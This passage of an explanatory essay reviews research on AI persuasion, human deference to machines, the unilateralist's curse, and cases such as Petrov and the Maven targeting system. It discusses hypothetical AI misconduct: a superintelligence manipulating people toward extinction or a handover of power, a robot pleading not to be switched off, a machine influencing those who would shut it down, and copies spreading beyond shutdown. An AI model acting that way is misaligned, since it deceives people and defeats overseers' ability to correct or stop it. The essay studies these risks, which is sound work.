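Persuasion also depends on whether people think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. People who knew that a recommendation came from a superintelligence might be even less inclined to argue.

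### What happens to accuracy

Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

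The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims may simply get more of them wrong. But listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made a larger share of them were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

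In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions, and people trusted it more when it promoted the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

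An accuracy rule would offer less protection against Metzinger's machine. The machine's findings about suffering might all be true, and a fact-checker cannot settle the moral question of whether they justify ending human births. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction matters to anyone who would accept human extinction only if people chose it freely. A machine could make only true statements and still give people far more reasons than they had time to inspect.

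### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to have a conversation on a set topic, usually for pay. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot as a general assistant. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally.

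Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a different group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about 1 point, which could be chance.

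The secret campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it come up. The mentions had little effect on people who saw them. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it promoted basic income as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Some people noticed that something was wrong. On average, the targeted group rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

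These results may explain why AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to models that beat expert persuaders, yet there is no evidence that these models have changed minds on a large scale. Outside experiments, people who don't want to discuss politics with a chatbot can talk to it about something else.

If a superintelligence advised humanity to stop reproducing, the advice would be the biggest news story in the world, and many people would ask the machine to explain itself. Even an oracle that spoke only when asked would have billions of conversations about it. The larger effect of an open conversation is therefore probably the better guide to how people would respond at first, but we can't infer much from it about what they would believe ten years later.

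### From policy opinions to having children

People lose nothing by changing their minds about basic income in a survey. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers, so being misled could lose them money. A persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer, and human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. When the persuader's answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human.

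The model's influence also declined as the quiz went on and people discovered that it was unreliable. They would not have this reason to distrust a superintelligence with a long record of good advice.

People may be harder to persuade when more money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. The successful AI fundraiser in the 2026 experiments asked for part of a £1 bonus and was instructed to get as much as it could, so either the smaller sum or those instructions could explain the difference.

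The evidence on strongly held opinions is mixed. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4 on the topics where people's views were strongest, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal. None of the issues was one that people build their lives around.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes a little closer, because it studied moral judgement. Short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's ratings of how immoral certain acts were, and the change remained at a later follow-up. The study had only 53 participants, and judging an act more harshly is much easier than giving up a child one had hoped for. All of these results are consistent with Metzinger's prediction that most people would never accept the machine's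 argument, but none of the experiments tested it.

How many people the machine would have to convince depends on what it recommends. To end reproduction, it would have to convince almost everybody. If it convinced half of all couples, the other half could keep the population steady by having about four children each. If it convinced 90% of every generation and the remaining couples had two children each, the population would fall by nine-tenths each generation, and 8 billion people would disappear in about ten generations, or 300 years. Even this assumes that the children of people who had rejected the argument were as easy to convince as everyone else's.

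Handing the future to artificial successors might need only one vote. Suppose 70% of voters opposed a handover, and the machine talked to all of them and persuaded 48%, the share of opponents who changed sides in the 2026 experiments. If it lost no supporters, about 64% of voters would then be in favour. The conversion rate would probably be lower on such an important question. But it wouldn't matter that the effect faded within months if people voted the next day and could not reverse the result. If the machine instead recommended that people stop having children, couples who agreed would have to stay convinced for years.

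### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

In an October 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. He was right about short typed conversations on policy. A superintelligence would presumably be even more persuasive, but nobody knows by how much.

The experiments give some reasons to expect a limit on how far AI can move people in a short conversation. World-class debaters moved people only 3.6 points more than random online workers did, which suggests that extra skill makes a modest difference in a quarter of an hour. AI did better by giving people more information, but reading speed limits how much they can take in. The models wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could read about 3,400 in that time, which is less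 than twice as many, and would have no time to reply. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that pattern continued, a machine that wrote as fast as people can read would gain less than 3 points more.

Making models larger would not make them much more persuasive either. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, raising a 10-point effect to 50 would take 25 successive tenfold increases. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* argues that intelligence alone is not enough for a machine to achieve whatever it likes through a single text or audio channel. Its author would be surprised if AI could do better than a charismatic leader who tailored the message to each person or could be in many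 places at once.

These calculations cover one method, giving a stranger many claims in a short time. A superintelligence might instead find better arguments, or spend years earning someone's trust. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies as persuasion, and the experiments hardly measure these. Linch places today's AI well within the human range on this broad definition, but argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that it could soon far exceed the most persuasive people. In informal role-played tests, people posing as a confined AI have sometimes persuaded others to release them, but there have been too few tests to show what a machine could do to a whole population.

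Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect even an honest machine to be very persuasive. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A very intelligent machine could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on such a machine's persuasive power, because deception and manipulation could only add to it.

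This kind of persuasion would work well on couples who were undecided about children, since the machine could point to true advantages of not having any, or offer them something they wanted more. It would fail with people who wanted children more than anything the machine could offer. To convince them, the machine would have to change what they wanted, or persuade them to put the interests of possible future people above their own wishes. Binder's argument gives no reason to think the machine could do this to nearly everyone.

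A machine might not need to be much better than the best human persuaders, though. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that people such as Napoleon and Lenin gained control of whole countries with human abilities, and that an AI could pick several promising politicians and help them do the same. The post also reports the main objection, that societies notice new methods of gaining power and push back. But they have had little time to adapt to AI, and the machine would be adapting too. It would need to persuade fewer people if the rest were willing to follow its advice without being convinced.

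## Obedience experiments and surveys: whether people overrule a machine

People can follow a machine's advice without being convinced by it, perhaps because they assume it knows better or find it awkward to refuse. Researchers have tested this by giving people a machine's advice and leaving them free to disregard it. In some experiments most people followed a machine that was wrong, while in others many rejected a machine that was better than they were. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could see how often the machine was right.

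### Following a machine that is wrong

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people spend some time with a guide robot, then put them through a simulated fire with artificial smoke and alarms. Half had watched the robot navigate badly minutes earlier. All 26 followed its directions in the emergency, though they were free to ignore them. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone.

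A sample of 26 is small. If 11% of people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group this size would still contain no refusers about one time in twenty. For the 13 people who had seen the robot fail, the same calculation allows for a refusal rate of up to about 21%. The participants may also have guessed that a university would not let a robot lead them into a real fire.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) raised the imagined stakes by having participants play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.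 The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but not that it was agreeing and disagreeing at random.

| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
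| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification 68% of the time with a humanoid that had a face and gestures, and 65% of the time with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

These people had good reason to give weight to a robot that seemed competent. They had seen each picture only briefly, and on average they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. They believed that the robot had analysed the picture, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing. In the laboratory, people who stuck to their answers had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who gave way (49). The experiments are therefore good evidence that people defer when they can't judge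 for themselves, but weaker evidence that they would act against something they were sure of.

People were also less likely to give way to the machine when they had first identified the target as a civilian than when they had identified it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues took this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The same reluctance could make people harder to persuade if a machine recommended the end of humanity. But some people still reversed their judgment, which is a problem for laws that rely on a human operator to catch an AI system's mistakes.

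### Switching off a robot that objects

Overruling a machine's opinion is different from shutting the machine down, especially if it asks people not to. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 participants not to and said it was scared, while it stayed silent with the other 42.

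Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one person in the silent group. The other 30 switched it off, but took about 10 seconds on average, roughly twice as long as people whose robot had said nothing. Some who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or said they had been free to choose.

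Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, so more of them might have switched it off if they had a good reason to. But the robot's plea was short and scripted, and they had known the robot for ten minutes. A superintelligence that people had relied on for years could give them much better reasons to leave it on, including true ones about what they would lose.

People hesitate less when another person tells them to go ahead. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment, based on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human learner. In another study, everyone followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. If an organisation decided to shut a machine down, the hesitation of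 the person pressing the button would probably not be the main obstacle, and the machine would do better to try to influence the people giving the orders.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people resist machines, from five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

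People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it because they had seen it make mistakes. This was true even of many who had seen it beat them. The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the task about business students, and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better.

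Participants were much more forgiving of people, and lost little confidence in human forecasts even after seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes. When they had equal confidence in the human and the model, most bet on the human. The pattern also appeared when they had to choose between the model and a stranger, so they were not only protecting their pride.

This could help people refuse a superintelligence, because even a rare mistake might make them trust it much less. But the statistical model could not explain its errors or argue that they were unimportant. People also did not start out averse to the model. In the first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in it at 3.0 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.7.

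In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and noted that people already use algorithms to help them choose films, investments and romantic partners. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small concession might therefore make a large plan easier to accept. For example, a machine could let governments choose the timetable for a handover of power without changing the handover itself.

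### Advice from language models

Unlike Dietvorst's statistical model, language models can defend their advice in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to stop listening to a model that keeps misleading them. Students answered 30 difficult questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for.

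The third of their four experiments involved 420 students, about half of whom had conversations with the model. In the first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer in the final conversation.

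| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

When students weren't shown the correct answers, they did not become any warier of an adviser that had been wrong every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.) Most students learned to resist it when they were shown the answers. But the 67% figure is more relevant to a superintelligence with a long record of good advice. After giving only four correct answers, the model talked two-thirds of the students out of a correct belief they had been almost certain of.

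The adviser's argument and record both mattered. Among other students, who saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer, no more than 25% switched in any version of the experiment. In a fourth experiment, people followed GPT-4.5's advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), at the Wharton School, found a similar willingness to follow faulty advice even when people had to ask for it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave about 1,300 people puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. Most could consult ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71% right when its answer was correct, but only 32% when it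 was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the answers available to them were wrong.

On puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong, people consulted it 53% of the time and followed its answer in about 80% of those cases. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles, and on the rest they either didn't consult ChatGPT or overruled it. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, but they still followed most of it.

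Advice may also discourage people from saying "I don't know", which is often the right response to a question as hard as whether humanity should continue. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

### What tips people one way or the other

In most of these results, people trust a machine a good deal at first and lose that trust when they see clear evidence of mistakes. Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good model after seeing its mistakes, while Holbrook's followed a robot that was guessing because they had no such evidence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whether students followed the machine depended on whether they learned the correct answers.

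Robinette's fire experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because half of the participants had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. The pressure to decide quickly may not explain this, since Shaw and Nave found that people given only 30 seconds for each puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%). Perhaps seeing one poor performance damages trust less than seeing 15 separate forecasts next to the correct results, or perhaps people in a smoke-filled corridor will follow any apparent guidance. Robinette's experiment had only 26 participants, too few to settle the question.

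Users of AI can err by trusting it too much or too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which some people followed AI advice over expert recommendations and against clear evidence, while others hesitated to accept predictions that were far more accurate than any person's. Explanations from the model did not remove the hesitant users' doubts.

People are more suspicious of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military dilemmas, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that it had any moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with the robot's advice but gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

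People may lose that suspicion when the machine gives a good argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that when an AI gave reasons for its moral recommendations, they swayed people about as much as pressure from other people did. Recommendations without reasons had less influence. Some users already bring moral questions to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable, and who adopted its judgements as their own standards.

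Metzinger's machine would be persuasive by these measures. It would give reasons and have a long record of good advice, and people would get no feedback on its advice about extinction until it was too late. But few people would be as unsure about wanting children as Holbrook's participants were about a picture they had glimpsed. Jones and colleagues found that the more confident students were at the start, the less often the adviser changed their minds.

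### What people say about machines and what they do

Many of these researchers also surveyed participants' attitudes to machines, so we can compare what people said with what they did. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 238 people with access to ChatGPT rated their trust in AI on a short questionnaire. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five people in six) had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice as someone with average trust. Attitude surveys can therefore help identify who is more likely to follow a machine.

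It is much less useful for predicting how many people will overrule a machine. Jones and colleagues ran one experiment in which none of the 128 students learned the correct answers. Afterwards, the students rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave an average of 4.0 to the adviser that had always been wrong in the earlier conversations and 3.0 to the one that had always been right, so they had noticed some difference. Yet in the final conversation they had followed the first adviser 89% of the time and the second 90%. Making people more sceptical may not help either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) mentions a study in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the effect of its false claims on their reasoning.

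People who know that a machine has misled them may not know why. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had learned the correct answers recognised that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but they thought it was almost as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them. People who made the same error about a superintelligence might ask its developers to fix it when they should shut it down.

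Survey answers also depend on how people interpret the question. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether the sentence "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot" sounded like a request or a free choice. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale, but responses varied widely. If people in the same experiment can interpret one plain sentence so differently, a poll that asks whether they would "let AI make political decisions" will combine answers to several questions. Some people will imagine a computer that sets bus timetables, and others a machine that replaces parliament. A poll on whether people fear losing control of AI has a similar problem, since "control" could refer to anything from privacy to human survival.

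Polls are more useful when people would refuse by stating an opinion, as in a vote. A poll taken a week before a referendum on handing power to a machine would be a fair guide to the result. It would be a much poorer guide to whether an official alone with the machine's advice would overrule it, or whether couples who told a pollster they rejected its advice against having children would still have them.

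### When a minority is enough

If 99% of people refused to carry out the machine's recommendation, they would stop any plan that needs almost everyone, such as a voluntary end to births. But some plans need only one determined group, such as a laboratory that gives a machine control of its own computers and the means to spread.

Suppose that 200 groups could each carry out such a plan, and that each has an independent 1% chance of trying. Any one group holds back with probability 0.99, so the probability that they all hold back is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one group tries is therefore about 87%. In general, if there are N groups and each has probability p of trying, the chance is

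1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Groups able to act | Each has a 0.1% chance of trying | Each has a 1% chance of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

With 200 groups, the overall chance stays below 5% only if each group has less than about a 1 in 3,900 chance of trying.

The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which aims to explain why harmful things can happen even when everyone involved means well. In the model, each group estimates how much good a plan would do, with some random error added to the true value, and acts if its estimate is above zero. When the plan is harmful, most groups will see that it is, but the group with the most optimistic error effectively decides whether it goes ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong,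 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the plan's true value is −1. Each group then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the plan for a good one, and with four groups there is about a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the plan's true value were about −2.3, 99 well-meaning groups in 100 would recognise it as harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 did what many others could have done but had not, and released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm.

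The same arithmetic also makes a plan unlikely to go ahead if any one group can block it. With 200 groups, each 99% likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them do is only about 13%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. The need for everyone's cooperation protects people against a recommendation to stop having children, as long as everyone remains free to ignore it. That protection disappears if one group that believes the machine finds a way to make other people infertile against their will.

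### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

The 87% figure assumes that the groups decide independently, but they might not, because they would all hear the same machine's arguments and follow the same news. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of finding an argument that makes each group 10% likely to act, and that otherwise no group acts. Each group still has a 1% chance of acting overall, but the chance that at least one acts is only about 10%. If all 200 groups always made the same decision, that chance would be 1%.

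The true figure could also be higher than 87%. If the 1% average came from two fanatical groups that were certain to try and 198 that never would, the chance of somebody trying would be 100%. A machine that wanted its plan carried out could also raise the odds by finding the groups most likely to agree and concentrating on persuading them.

A group that tried to carry out the plan could still fail. If only one attempt in ten worked, each group's chance of carrying it out would be 0.1%, and the overall chance would fall to 18%. If one group were caught early, that might also discourage others or lead governments to stop them.

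Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could require a higher estimate of the plan's value before acting. In an example where the true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1, a group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. They could also let somebody else decide. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggested deferring to existing laws and customs where these would prevent the problem, and summed up the approach as "comply in action, defy in thought".

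This advice applies to blocking a plan as well as carrying one out, so it would also discourage one government from blocking a course that a machine had recommended and every other government had accepted. If the course is irreversible, however, wrongly blocking it is a lesser mistake than wrongly taking it, because people can still reconsider.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes the idea that acting alone is especially likely to do harm. The objection is reasonable when it comes to stopping a dangerous machine, because an engineer who shuts it down without permission is also acting alone. If 200 engineers could each shut the machine down, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. But this helps only if a single switch stops the machine. If copies were running in 200 places, and each operator had an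 independent 99% chance of switching theirs off, the chance that at least one copy kept running would also be 87%.

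## Observed cases: what happened when people overruled, followed or withdrew a system

Most people in these experiments had little to lose by being wrong. In real cases the stakes have sometimes been far higher, and somebody had to enforce the decision as well as make it. Such cases are few, and journalists have reconstructed some of them from the accounts of unnamed officials.

### Petrov and the five missiles

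Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. His job was to check any warning of an American missile attack and pass it on. A siren went off, and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and then reported four more missiles.

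Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that any delay would leave his leaders less time. It took him another 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles were coming. Three decades later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds that night at 50-50.

He had several reasons for doubting the computer. He understood that a US first strike would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances. Under his instructions, the decision had to rest on the computer's readouts, so he was relying on evidence he was supposed to treat as secondary.

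Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana were in line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's sensors to look like the hot gas from a rocket. The satellite system had come into service only that year. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle, so that one reflection could not trigger both.

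Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and it is unclear whether he saved the world, as people often say he did. At least three command centres above his would have assessed the warning, and the computer may have sent it to the General Staff automatically. Soviet forces were also organised to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, so a satellite alarm alone would probably not have led to a launch. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide, and Petrov couldn't have known whether they would.

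His choice was reasonable even if the alarm had a 50-50 chance of being real. If he wrongly called it false, his leaders would lose some minutes of warning but could still retaliate, whereas wrongly calling it real might help to start a war. People who doubt a machine's advice to end humanity have a similar reason to refuse it.

Petrov's case is encouraging about human judgement, but he had advantages that people might not have against a superintelligence. The radar operators' information was independent of the satellites, and nobody was manipulating either source to make them agree. A superintelligence faking an attack could avoid showing a suspiciously small number of missiles, such as the five Petrov saw, and might be able to tamper with the radar as well. Petrov's computer also gave no arguments, only a repeated alert that he could weigh against what he knew about war.

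The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed his colleagues, who were trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. His superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, which did little to encourage others to follow his example. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service.

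### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, to recommend targets. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the software ranks the aircraft and weapons available to hit them. Human analysts are responsible for checking the AI's labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as was possible before.

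A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received a longer review, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners choose fixed targets, such as military bases, well before a war. According to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would normally have checked such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

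The time available for each decision depends mostly on the number of reviewers. CSIS describes exercises in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If everyone in a team of a given size worked for 12 hours, and each target needed only one reviewer, they could spend the following time on each of 1,000 targets:

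| Reviewers | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours |

These figures show how a military could lose most of its human scrutiny without formally removing anyone's right to say no, though they are not figures for Iran. Maven saves analysts time collecting data, and commanders can use that time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets with fewer people.

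On the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighboring pharmacy in Minab, southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base.

Reporters have given different accounts of the cause. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for failing to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new images and search the internet. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's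 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note got lost between systems that did not share information.

The claim that people relied too much on AI comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises the investigation, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. The headline overstates these findings, since AI was only one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human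 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven was also using Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web).

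The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had still not published them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). In October it planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

The accounts are compatible. People could have left an old entry in a database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and a reviewer could have approved it because nothing on the screen suggested a problem. A right to refuse does little good when the reviewer sees only information that supports the recommendation. Petrov heard from the radar operators before he decided, whereas in Minab the analyst's note seems never to have reached the people who needed it.

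It is harder to say how far people deferred to Maven in general. The best evidence would be the share of its suggestions that they rejected, and how often they were right to do so. One terrible mistake among more than 1,000 targets gives neither figure, and people made such mistakes before they had AI. But Maven's advocates have no better evidence. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found nothing to support the claim that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

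Maven recommends actions within a war that people have already chosen to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether striking more targets leads to victory, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with success. A superintelligence could also advise on that larger question. People might then find it harder to notice a bad recommendation, because the same machine could have supplied both the plan and the standard for judging it.

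### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026 the US government withdrew two whole models from use, whereas Petrov and the officers using Maven had to judge a single output. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, about the company's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

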